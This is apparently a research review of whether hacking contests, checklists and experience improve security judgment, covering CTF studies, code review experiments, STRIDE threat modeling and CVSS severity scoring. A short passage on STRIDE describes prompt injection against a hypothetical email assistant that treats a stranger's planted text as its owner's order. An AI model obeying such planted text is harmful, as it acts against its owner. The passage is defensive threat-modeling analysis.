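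Players' ratings of their own skill were a poor guide to their performance. Some who called themselves average solved more tasks than some who called themselves experienced, and two players at their first contest solved many. Three players said they had learned nothing on the first day. One of them later solved every task and another got stuck on some, so the first may have found the tasks too easy and the second too hard. If players judge themselves this badly, the rising self-ratings at the Michigan club are weak evidence that members' skill improved.

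The researchers also asked players what it means to have a security mindset. Together, the answers describe someone who thinks about the consequences of actions, looks for flaws from a hacker's point of view and tells the right person so that the flaws get fixed. Meinsma and colleagues took this to mean that the mindset includes wanting to improve security as well as thinking like an attacker. These are students' opinions, and the study did not test whether anyone had the mindset or acquired it. None of the 18 challenges asked players to fix a flaw, so the contest gave them no practice at improving security.

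Meinsma and colleagues then tried to match every task to an American list of the knowledge and skills that cybersecurity jobs require. They often had to settle for entries as vague as "knowledge of fundamental cyber concepts, principles, limitations, and effects". Job descriptions this loose make it hard to show that a puzzle prepares people for the job.

### A comparison with random assignment

Random assignment can separate the effect of training from the ability people bring with them, which self-ratings and contest scores can't do. *An exploratory study of mode efficacy in cybersecurity training* (Workman, 2021) randomly assigned 209 computer-science undergraduates to four versions of a cybersecurity course with the same teacher and textbook. The first version had lectures, laboratory work and ordinary tests. The second replaced some of the tests with simulations that guided students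 through finding and correcting flawed code. The third used two live events instead, a hackathon and an online CTF, and the fourth included both the simulations and the live events.

At the end, every student took the same 500-point assessment. Half of it consisted of case studies based on real incidents, in which students had to work out what had gone wrong. In the other half, they had to find and repair ten major flaws in a web application. Students in the ordinary course averaged 233 points, compared with 256 in the course with live events, 301 in the one with simulations and 389 in the one with both. The difference between the ordinary course and the course with live events was not statistically significant.

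The result may mean that contests mainly help people who have already had guided practice, which would fit the trouble beginners have with puzzles. But Workman compared the combined course only with the ordinary one, not with simulations alone. Students on the combined course may also have spent more hours practising.

Something in the paper's statistics must also be wrong. It reports standard deviations of less than one point for all four groups, which would mean that students on the same course got almost identical scores. With so little variation, a gap of 23 points between groups of about 50 students would almost certainly be statistically significant. The ranking of the four courses is therefore more reliable than the exact figures, but still not very reliable.

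Even if the figures are right, they come from an assessment at the end of the course that covered the kinds of flaw the course had taught. Workman did not test the students again months later or on a different kind of system.

### Building and breaking

Most contests reward people for finding flaws that the organisers planted. In Build It, Break It, Fix It, the contestants write the software themselves, so the flaws are their own. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) designed the contest partly because they saw no reason to assume that people who are good at breaking software are also good at building it securely.

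The contest has three phases of about two weeks each:

1. Teams write a program to a specification that includes security goals. They earn points if it works correctly and runs fast.
2. Teams read the source code of each other's programs and look for flaws. They must submit a test that proves each flaw, and a security flaw is worth four times as much as an ordinary bug. Teams that find the same flaw share the points.
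3. Builders repair their programs. If one repair deals with several reports, the builder loses points for only one flaw.

Building and breaking have separate scores and prizes. In one task, teams wrote the software for a bank and a cash machine that exchange messages while an attacker sits between them. One program encrypted its messages, but an attacker could still tell successful withdrawals from failed ones, and a breaking team used that difference to work out a customer's balance. Nobody had planted the flaw, and the builders presumably thought encryption had dealt with the problem.

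Ruef and colleagues analysed contests held in 2015 with 116 teams. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper with the same title as Ruef's, added another contest, bringing the total to 156 teams. Most contestants were adults who had just finished a series of online cybersecurity courses, and they had been programming for nearly ten years on average.

Teams that had built a working program were better at finding security flaws in other people's programs. After adjusting for team size and contest, they found about 5.4 more flaws than other breaking teams in the first analysis and about 4.0 more in the second, though the true difference in the second could be anything from almost zero to about eight. Teams found roughly one more flaw for each additional member. Automated tools gave no meaningful advantage, probably because they find crashes and similar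 general errors, while many of the security flaws in these programs were design mistakes.

Building plausibly helps because someone who has just spent two weeks on a problem knows which parts are difficult and where they were tempted to take a shortcut. If so, an AI company looking for people to attack its models might benefit from asking some of those who trained them.

The contest can't confirm this explanation, because nearly all the breaking teams had also tried to build a program. Of the 141 breaking teams in the second analysis, 115 had a program that qualified, 18 had tried to build one and failed, and only 8 had not tried. So the comparison is largely between teams that succeeded at building and teams that failed, and those that failed may just have been weaker programmers. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and say their results show correlation, not cause. The analysis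 also recorded only whether a team's program had qualified. It did not test whether the teams with the most secure programs found the most flaws, or whether practice at breaking makes people build more securely.

The contests suggest that secure building depends partly on knowledge that has little to do with imagining attacks. The odds of having a reported security flaw were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++ as for programs in safer languages such as Java or Go. Successful builders also typically used existing cryptographic libraries instead of writing their own encryption. A good choice of language or library prevents a whole class of mistakes, even if the builder hasn't thought of a particular attack. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) studied 94 of the contest's programs and found that programmers with a baseline of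 security experience still made security errors. Votipka's thesis attributes some of these errors to difficulty understanding complex security concepts.

Even a contest as careful as this one shows little about how well people judge safety. Researchers had to treat a program as free of security flaws if nobody had reported one, although the breaking teams may have lacked the time or skill to find one. Ruef and colleagues suggested using professional testers as a baseline to estimate how much the contestants had missed. Breaking teams earned no points for correctly deciding that a program was sound. A team that decided this early would have had more time for weaker targets, but nobody recorded or checked such decisions.

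In the third phase, builders' repairs addressed only 23%, 38% and 45% of the accepted reports in the three contests. Teams that could no longer win had little reason to continue, and online students needed only a minimum score to pass. The researchers had wanted to measure each program's quality by its score after repairs, but had to abandon that plan.

### Students who had never studied security

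If contests develop a way of thinking, people without that experience should lack it. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) tested this indirectly in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* by giving 15 undergraduates a building task modelled on the first phase of Build It, Break It, Fix It. Only two had taken a security-related course, in both cases on cryptography.

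The students worked alone for an hour on a text adventure game, thinking aloud. The game gives players a passcode when they stop so that they can resume later. The students had to design the passcode system and secure the rest of the game. The researchers told them that players would try to cheat and that other participants might try to break their code, but did not say how.

Thirteen of the 15 students showed some awareness of threats. Nine described a possible attack or attacker, and eight carried out an attack on the game or on their own design. One student noticed straight away that a player on the third level could have earned at most four health upgrades, so a passcode with six would indicate cheating. Another typed the name of a later level and found that the unfinished game let him skip to it.

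The students' defences were often weak. Three disguised the passcode by shifting each letter along the alphabet, which is easy to undo. One of them guessed that this was useless as cryptography but might be better than nothing. The instructions mentioned cheating, but when asked to describe the task in their own words, only six students said it was about security or preventing cheating. Those six thought of more threats and defences on average than the others. Two students showed no awareness of threats, and one of them assumed that nobody would be crazy enough to overload the game on purpose.

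Jensen and colleagues concluded that most students already have the beginnings of a security mindset, which ordinary programming courses could develop with a few suitable assignments. This suggests the mindset is less of a rare gift than some hackers think. But the researchers did not compare these students with experienced attackers, and they counted signs of security thinking without grading its quality. They also did not run the second phase, so nobody knows whether the students who thought of the most threats would have been the best at breaking other people's games.

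Somebody had also told the students to expect cheats, a warning that real work may not provide. It may have helped them the way the hint about the story helped Gick and Holyoak's students. Long experience of attacks could still be valuable if it makes people ask, unprompted, who might cheat. Testing that would require a task that doesn't mention opponents.

### Who enters contests and who stays

Many skilled hackers have won contests, but this doesn't prove that contests made them skilled. People who are already good at computing are more likely to enter, and the better they do, the more likely they are to enter again. Cai and Zhang offer contest results as evidence that the Michigan club is effective, including a ranking among the top 25 teams in a national contest and a member who came fifth in the country. Nobody can tell how much the club contributed without knowing how good the members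 were when they joined, or how similar students did without the club.

Studies tend to miss beginners who struggle. Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners try to exploit 51 flawed programs, and note in *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot* that beginners often get frustrated and quit. A survey of a club's active members misses everyone who left after a bad first month. The Hague study had a similar problem on a small scale, as players who solved many tasks also answered more of the researchers' questions.

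Self-selection matters less to an employer who is hiring than to one who is training staff, because a contest can be a good test of ability even if it teaches nothing. An AI company that recruits a contest champion gets someone who can find certain kinds of flaw, wherever the skill came from. If it instead sends its policy staff on a CTF course, hoping they will learn to think like the champion, it is relying on the training to cause the skill, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

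The evidence supports near transfer. People who practise finding flaws, especially with some guidance, probably get better at finding similar flaws in similar systems, and building a program may help them break others of the same kind. These studies don't establish far transfer to unfamiliar systems, rating risk or judging safety, because none of them tested it. A test would need several hundred volunteers, randomly split in half between months of contests and some other technical course. Six months later, both groups would examine a type of system new to them both. Some of the systems should have no known flaws, so that researchers could count how often each group raised false alarms and how often it correctly reported finding nothing wrong.

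## Checklists and experience in code review and threat modeling

In code review, developers read each other's changes before they go live. Researchers can compare checklists with experience quite directly here by planting flaws in code and counting how many each reviewer finds. In threat modeling, which comes earlier in a project, people study a system's design and list what could go wrong and who could cause it. Both tasks involve finding failures, and both have well-known written procedures.

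### Thirty hired reviewers

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review a small web application. The application had seven known flaws of three common types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form meant for ordinary text.

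None of the reviewers found all seven flaws. They did poorly overall, some much worse than others, and their performance did not correlate with experience or education. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw.

This result is weaker evidence against the value of experience than it looks. With 30 people, only a fairly strong correlation would have been statistically significant. The reviewers were also developers who had mostly spent their careers building software. Votipka's comparison of hackers and testers suggested that what matters is the variety of flaws a person has seen, which years in a job measure poorly.

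### An instruction and two checklists

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested checklists in an online experiment with 150 people, most of them working software engineers. Each reviewed about 160 lines of Java code that registered new users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

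The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. The first group just reviewed the code. The second also learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third got the same instructions and a 22-item checklist, which the researchers had shortened from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The fourth got the same instructions and a seven-item checklist with only questions relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

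| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction only | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

With the instruction, the share of reviewers who found the weak algorithm roughly tripled, and the share who found the password in the log rose from almost zero to nearly half. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond the effect of the instruction. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a gain of ten percentage points, so the shorter list may have helped a little with the weak algorithm.

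The reviewers' own explanations suggest why the lists added so little. Some had already spotted a flaw before they reached the item about it. Most of those who had a list and still missed the weak algorithm blamed a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice. That reviewer looked in the right place but didn't know MD5 was weak, a fact short enough to include in the list. A few others complained that the list wasn't specific enough. For other people the list worked as intended. One hadn't noticed what the program was logging until they read the item about it and went back to look.

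Experience helped when it involved the particular mistake. Only one person without a security instruction found the password in the log. That person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about logging card numbers and similar data, so the useful experience in this case was reading written warnings. Years spent programming, writing Java or reviewing code made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. People who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code were more likely to find the log flaw. Two security engineers tried the task before the experiment, reading the code before the checklist, and both found both flaws. However, there were only two of them, and they knew the subject was security.

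The participants were volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the link left before finishing. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than the average reviewer, which could make a checklist less useful to them.

The size of the instruction's effect is also a reason to be cautious about attributing hackers' results to skill. An attacker who finds more flaws than an ordinary developer may be more skilled, but the attacker has also been asked to look for flaws, while the developer has usually been asked to check that the code works. A fair comparison would give both the same instruction. Jensen and colleagues' students had a similar advantage, because they knew that players would cheat.

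However, people can only respond to a request with what they already know. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, many developers who had missed a common flaw found it once they were told it was there, but 60 still could not. Less direct prompting may not work at all. *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment in which researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three ways before reviewing code, but the priming made no significant difference. Many of the freelancers thought about security, but only intermittently, and they noticed different things.

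Checklists may be more useful to people writing code than to people reviewing it. Braz and colleagues cite a study of reports to HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new flaw when developers had not followed OWASP's checklist while writing the code. The study compared projects that did and didn't use the list, so some of the difference may exist because teams that fill in checklists are more careful in other ways.

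### STRIDE and an assistant that reads email

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is the best-known checklist for threat modeling. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Adam Featured on Inside MedTech Innovation*, a post about a podcast interview with the threat-modeling specialist Adam Shostack, describes the aim as extending threat modeling beyond sessions that depended on experts. STRIDE is therefore an attempt to put some of what experienced people know into a form others can use.

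The analyst starts by drawing a diagram of the people and outside systems that use the system, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the flows between them. The analyst also writes down assumptions, such as whether connections are encrypted. The kind of element determines which of the six STRIDE threat categories apply to it. All six apply to a program, for instance, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to a user. For each pairing of an element with a category, the analyst works through a tree of specific threats, discards any that the assumptions rule out, and documents the rest.

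Suppose a company is building an AI assistant that reads a person's email, drafts replies and can send them. The six categories might suggest threats like these:

- Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. An outsider sends a message that seems to come from the owner's manager and asks for a file.
- Tampering means changing data without permission. Somebody alters the notes the assistant keeps about the owner's preferences.
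- Repudiation means denying an action. The owner denies having approved a message, and no record shows whether the owner or the assistant decided to send it.
- Information disclosure means revealing something private. The assistant mentions a confidential message in a reply to a stranger.
- Denial of service means making a system unavailable. A flood of long messages keeps the assistant from handling real ones.
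- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers reserved for someone else. A stranger's email contains text that the assistant treats as an order from its owner.

The last example is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an AI model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. An analyst could easily miss this attack while using STRIDE correctly. An incoming email is a data flow, so an analyst using STRIDE asks whether anyone could alter, read or block it on the way. A hostile email can pass all three checks because it arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. To see the danger, the analyst has to consider the assistant itself and know that AI models sometimes follow instructions in what they read. Designers of ordinary mail programs had little reason to worry about this. Once someone has described the attack, an analyst can easily add it to the tree.

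### How much students found with STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 final-year master's students in computer science could use STRIDE. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams to analyze the design of a digital publishing system for newspapers. They had three lectures, a four-hour supervised session and about ten days to finish at home. Two of the researchers then checked every threat the teams reported.

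On average, 81% of the threats a student team reported were correct (precision), but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied to the system (recall). In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security controls already in place, and their precision was 76% and their recall 31%.

The students missed threats that were listed in the published catalogue they were using, so the failure of checklists to cover what nobody has thought of yet can't explain the misses. The researchers took their list of applicable threats from the same catalogue. They counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry there, and counted as missed only those entries that a team had left out. A team that thought of a sound threat outside the catalogue would have got no credit for it. The researchers found no particular threat that everyone forgot. They suspected that the teams were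 overwhelmed, since the tree for denial of service alone had 20 endings.

The teams' results also varied widely, even though they all had the same catalogue. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, and another found 8 of 60. The time a team spent didn't explain the difference. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they had a better idea of how many there were. The students generally thought the method was fairly easy and did not seem to realise how many threats they had missed. This matters for judging safety because a manager who saw one of their neat and mostly accurate reports would have little reason to suspect that threats were missing.

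The study had no group working without STRIDE, so it can't show how much the method helped, but the third year offers a hint. Before the STRIDE analysis, the researchers asked the four teams how the system should confirm who its users were, and all four assumed that it would without saying how. Afterwards, the teams asked for strong passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins. They had also spent longer with the system by then, but the earlier gap looks like the sort of basic omission a checklist should prevent.

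Procedures can also affect which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of threat analysis in industry, one that considered risk at the start and one that left it to the end. Participants who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who left it to the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two groups were equally productive, so the choice depends on whether a company wants a longer list of threats or one with more high-priority threats.

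### New York City Cyber Command

Threat modeling has also been tried with people who defend real systems. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to 25 staff and contractors at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computers. The organisation had previously relied mostly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines.

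The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity, adapted from military planning. The user starts with an objective and the assets that support it, then picks the asset that all the others depend on. The user works out what that asset does, what it needs, and what would prevent each need from being met, then considers who or what could cause that failure and plans defences. Participants practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and on an imaginary online shop, then each spent an hour applying the method to their own job.

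They came up with 147 defensive measures, 64% of which the organisation did not already have. They also identified eight new areas of threat, including weak control of physical access. A month later, 20 of the 25 were using the method regularly. Over 120 days, the measures they had designed blocked 541 attempted intrusions, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and led to fixes for three flaws in public-facing servers.

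Those results are impressive for about two hours per person, but there was no comparison group. The organisation wanted to limit time away from work, so the researchers could test only one method. Some of the 541 attempts might have failed anyway. Any structured hour spent thinking about how one's own systems could fail might have helped as much, just as an instruction produced most of the effect in Braz's experiment.

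Center of Gravity also differs from STRIDE's trees in that it contains only questions, with no list of threats, and people who knew the city's systems well answered them. In that respect it is closer to Klein's premortem, in which a team explains an imagined disaster. The New York results are better evidence that a procedure can bring out what experienced people know than that it can replace them.

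### When medical-device experts leave the procedure

Experts who are free to choose their own method tend not to work through a system in order. Regulators require threat modeling for medical devices but don't prescribe a method. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched 12 specialists in medical-device security, most with at least a decade of experience. Each thought aloud for up to half an hour about each of two mock devices, chosen at random from an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer.

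Experts went through the diagram in sequence, one component or one connection at a time, in only 7 of the 24 sessions. In six, the expert followed a use of the device from beginning to end, such as a surgeon moving the robot's arm. In the other 11, experts mixed approaches or had no visible order. An expert might start with one component, think of a threat there, and then search the rest of the system for other places where it applied. Half the experts used a different approach on each of their two devices.

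The experts' thinking broadly followed four questions popular among threat modelers: what the team is making, how it could fail, how to respond and whether the analysis was thorough enough. But they took the questions in any order and often proposed a defence before naming a threat. For example, only five mentioned elevation of privilege, although all 12 recommended controls on who may do what. Counting the STRIDE categories an expert names would therefore underestimate what the expert has considered.

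The experts drew many of their ideas from past jobs, even for unfamiliar devices. One expert who knew nothing about surgical robots immediately suggested that there might be open network ports, because manufacturers tend to leave some open to send updates. This is near transfer, from one kind of connected device to another. One of the experts complained that the formal process forbids worthwhile digressions.

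Thompson and colleagues favour this freedom and recommend software that supports it. They acknowledge that they did not measure how well any approach worked. The experts all said they worked this way in their jobs, but experts can have bad habits, and nobody counted the threats they missed. The interviewer also prompted anyone who got stuck, so some of the coverage came from a list the researchers had prepared.

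However, only two of the 12 experts explicitly raised whether a single attack could harm many patients at once, which the American regulator asks manufacturers to consider. A one-line reminder would probably have helped even these very experienced people. None of the experts checked their finished work for missed threats either. When they reached the question of whether they had done a good enough job, they discussed which defences to prioritise and who else, such as the hospital or the patient, would have to deal with the remaining risk. That is reasonable to discuss, but it doesn't show how many threats nobody had thought of.

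### Whether a checklist raises the floor

A common compromise is that checklists raise the minimum standard of review, while experience improves the best work. A checklist reminds everyone of the basics, which helps the weakest reviewers most. But checklists are based on past failures, so reviewers need experience or imagination to find new kinds of flaw.

The evidence only modestly supports the first half of this claim. In Braz's experiment, the instruction raised the floor a long way, and the checklists added little or nothing. Scandariato's students all had the same detailed catalogue, but the weakest team still missed more than four fifths of the threats that applied. Thompson and colleagues cite another study that assigned practitioners and novices to one of three threat-modeling methods and found wide variation among people using the same method. A list seems to set a floor only if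 people work through all of it and know enough to answer its questions. Ontario's surgical checklists may have achieved little for a similar reason.

The second half is plausible, and the email assistant shows how it could happen, but these studies don't test it. Braz and colleagues chose flaws that their checklists covered, and Scandariato and colleagues gave credit only for threats in the catalogue. To test it, researchers would have to plant some flaws that are on the checklist and some that aren't. If finding new flaws takes experience, seasoned attackers should do much better than other reviewers on the unlisted flaws, while a checklist should narrow the gap on the listed ones. The test could also show whether a checklist makes reviewers worse at finding unlisted flaws. People who feel sure that the list is complete may stop looking when they reach the end, and would then find fewer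 of these flaws than people who had only been told to look.

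## Whether attack experience improves estimates of risk

Someone who finds a flaw usually also has to rate its severity, so that the people repairing the system know what to fix first. On Kahneman and Klein's account, attackers have no particular reason to be good at this, because they seldom learn whether a flaw they rated as severe later caused harm. Researchers have compared people's ratings using the software industry's standard checklist for severity.

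### Scoring a flaw from 0 to 10

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the answers to eight multiple-choice questions into a number from 0 to 10, called the base score. Each answer has a fixed weight, and a formula combines the weights. A score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and a score of 9.0 or above is critical. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system.

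Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, give the example of a flaw in an old Windows program for editing fax cover pages. An attacker who got somebody to open a specially made file could run their own code on that person's computer. The table shows the answers from FIRST's expert panel, except for scope, which the researchers left out of their study and which is assumed here to be unchanged.

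| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How close must the attacker get? (attack vector) | Local | 0.55 |
| Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? (attack complexity) | Low | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account first? (privileges required) | None | 0.85 |
| Must somebody else do something? (user interaction) | Required | 0.62 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? (scope) | Unchanged | Decides which formula applies |
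| How much secret information could leak? (confidentiality) | High | 0.56 |
| How much could the attacker alter? (integrity) | High | 0.56 |
| How badly could the attacker disrupt the system? (availability) | High | 0.56 |

The first four weights measure how easy the attack is and give 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 1.83. The last three, each 0.56, measure the damage and give 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or about 5.87. The total is 7.71, which the system rounds up to 7.8 and rates as high severity.

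The arithmetic is fixed, but analysts can disagree about the answers that go into it. One analyst might reason that because the file would probably arrive by email, the attack comes over the network. The first weight then becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 8.8.

FIRST insists that the CVSS score measures severity and not risk, because it doesn't reflect how likely anyone is to attack a particular company or what the company would lose. Yet when Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 56% said they used it in assessing risk. Some industry rules also depend on the score. For instance, merchants who accept credit cards are supposed to have no flaws that score above four.

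### Professionals compared with students

Allodi and colleagues asked 73 people to score 30 flaws in 90 minutes, using only short written descriptions and a summary of the rules. Thirty-five were master's students in computer science with no security training, and 19 were master's students who had studied security for three or four years. The other 19 were security professionals, including penetration testers and auditors, with a median of six years' experience and no university degree in security. None had used this version of CVSS before, and everyone attended the same introductory seminar. An answer counted as correct if it matched the FIRST panel's answer.

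Security knowledge clearly helped. The professionals made fewer errors than the untrained students on all seven questions, but they clearly beat the security students only on whether an attack requires someone other than the attacker to act. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that the professionals got this wrong 28% of the time, compared with 45% for both groups of students. On attack complexity, the professionals and the security students were each wrong 35% of the time and the untrained students 47%. With 19 professionals and 19 security students, the study could have missed modest differences between the two groups.

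A few years of coursework therefore helped about as much as several years on the job. The professionals may have done better on user interaction because they had seen how people respond to warnings and attachments, which lectures rarely cover.

Thirteen of the professionals also described their backgrounds, which provides more direct evidence about attack experience. Those who said they knew more than a novice about attack techniques made fewer errors about how close an attacker must get and how complex the attack is. Professionals with more years in security made fewer errors about user interaction and the privileges an attacker needs. Neither attack knowledge nor years of experience had a statistically significant effect on errors in the three questions about damage.

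The estimated benefit of attack knowledge was about as large for the damage questions as for the others, but more uncertain. These results don't establish that attackers can judge how an attack works but not how much harm it does, a pattern that would fit Schneier's view that consequences are a matter for domain experts. They don't rule it out either, because they come from only thirteen people, who rated their own knowledge.

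The answers of three randomly chosen participants show how much errors can change a score. For the fax flaw, a professional thought the victim wouldn't have to do anything, which gives a score of 8.4. A security student thought the attacker would need an account, which gives 7.3. A computer-science student got all seven answers wrong, which gives 5.0, or medium, and said they were confident. Such confidence was unusual among the untrained students, who were confident about only 26% of their ratings, compared with roughly half for the two trained groups. Confident raters of any background made somewhat fewer errors about leaked and altered data.

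These results all measure agreement with a panel. Its members have more experience than most analysts, but their answers are opinions about a written description, and no one checked them against what criminals later did with the flaws.

### Disagreeing with one's own ratings

Wunder and colleagues found that people who score security flaws for a living often disagree. Their 196 participants had used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for 6.5 years on average. Each scored four flaws from a set of eight, most of them very common types. When a flaw let an attacker take over a computer through a document opened in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% classed the attack as local and 40% as coming over the network. CVSS also asked about scope, which is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, and participants split about 60 to 40 on this for every flaw examined. One wrote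 that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". FIRST, which maintains CVSS, removed the question from version 4.0, released in late 2023.

The researchers chose questions that experienced users had found troublesome, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary flaws. But those questions covered the top three types of flaw on a widely used list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

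Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity category, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings changed category. Some of these changes may have been small, because changing a single answer can move a score across a category boundary. This kind of inconsistency, in which the same person rates the same flaw differently, is a large part of why simple formulas predicted better than Goldberg's clinicians. CVSS doesn't remove it, because a person still has to choose the answers that go into its formula.

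Neither years of using CVSS nor attending an official course made a difference to how many answers participants got right. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, and those who could correctly answer questions about difficult cases in it did better still. This is less surprising given that the researchers took the right answers from that documentation. About 30% of participants had never read it.

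One participant admitted falsely answering that the attacker would need physical access, to get the low score they thought the flaw deserved. If many people do this, the score mainly reflects an expert's intuition about severity. That might be an improvement if experienced people's intuitions are good, but nobody can tell from the score whether they are.

### Calibration

To test someone's intuitions about risk, researchers need estimates that events can prove wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them will happen.

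Suppose three hackers each estimate how likely criminals are to use each of 100 flaws within a year, and criminals end up using five.

- Ana gives every flaw a 5% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are no help in deciding what to repair first.
- Ben gives ten flaws a 30% chance and the rest 2%. Criminals use three of his ten and two of the other 90. He is well calibrated and has also picked out the flaws most worth repairing.
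- Carl picks the same ten flaws as Ben but gives each a 90% chance. He knows as much as Ben about which flaws matter, but he is badly overconfident.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. Ben scores 0.041, Ana 0.048 and Carl 0.077. Carl comes last, behind someone who can't tell the flaws apart, because seven of his confident predictions were wrong.

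Kahneman and Klein would worry about an expert like Carl, who has a real skill but too much faith in it. A company that had kept a record of his forecasts could learn to treat his 90% forecasts as 30%, and his advice would then be as good as Ben's. Without that record, the company would only notice that Carl sounds much surer than Ben.

Few companies have records of how accurate their advisers' past estimates were, so they tend to judge advisers by experience and reputation. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2014) tested whether signs like these identify people who estimate well. In four surveys on different areas of computer security, 271 people made estimates that could be checked against actual observations. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. More experienced people tended to rate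 their own expertise higher, so an employer who treats the two as separate evidence may be counting the same thing twice.

How closely a person agreed with the other experts was a better predictor of calibration. The average correlation was 0.41, so agreement accounts for about a sixth of the variation in calibration between people. This is a reason to ask several experts and to be wary of one whose estimates are far from the rest, though a hacker who has noticed something new will also be far from the rest. Agreement is probably less useful for harms that nobody has seen yet, because experts who learned from the same past may all be wrong in the same way.

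Holm's participants were security specialists of various kinds, so the result concerns experience in general, and attackers could be an exception. Showing that they are would require scoring attackers and other specialists on the same questions.

### Whether attackers are less prone to bias

One reason attackers might be an exception is that they soon find out when they have been too optimistic, such as when a password they assumed would work fails. However, the US intelligence agencies' research arm has funded work on the idea that attackers have predictable biases that defenders can exploit.

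Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, had 61 skilled attackers spend two eight-hour days trying to steal data from an imitation company network. Everyone had passed a skills test. The network had 38 machines, and the only complete route to the most valuable data ran through 13 of them. One group of 20 attacked the plain network. The other attackers met a version with planted cues, each meant to trigger a particular bias. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, describe several:

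- Some ordinary accounts had names that made them look like administrators' accounts. This cue targeted base-rate neglect, which is giving too much weight to a striking detail and too little to how common something is.
- A file of notes mentioned login details that offered a quick but risky way forward, beside a slower and safer one. This cue targeted loss aversion, on the theory that attackers would dislike losing time.
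- Folders contained files with tempting names and no value, to exploit availability bias.

Attackers in the plain network aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 50% for the later of the two groups that met the cues. They also got further, though that difference was barely significant and most people in every group were stuck near the start. The file of notes seems to have had the largest effect, drawing attackers to a machine they would otherwise have mostly ignored.

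Skilled attackers can clearly be misled, but it is less clear that bias was responsible. Trying login details found in a file is often sensible because real companies leave working passwords in files, so even a perfectly rational attacker would waste time on a good decoy. The cue for base-rate neglect, the bias most relevant to rating risk, produced no clear change in behaviour. The groups also took part at different times, so they may have differed in ways other than the cues.

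Questionnaire results suggest that attitudes to risk don't vary with attacking skill. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 GAMBiT participants who had taken standard tests of reflective thinking, willingness to take risks, and resistance to being swayed by a question's wording. Attackers in the expert division, who had done best on the skills test, did not differ significantly from the others on any of these measures. All 33 were fairly skilled and the groups were small, so the study provides little evidence about how attackers compare with people who have never attacked anything.

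A study of defenders found more benefit from experience. In *Human-Centric Approach to Cyber Threat Identification*, Lugo, Juozapavicius and colleagues (2025) put 49 participants in a military cyber exercise through a simulated break-in. Participants read logs and screenshots step by step, and could stop at any point to send a report to their security chief. The researchers graded each report from zero to three on whether it identified the attackers' aims, the weaknesses they had used and the traces they had left.

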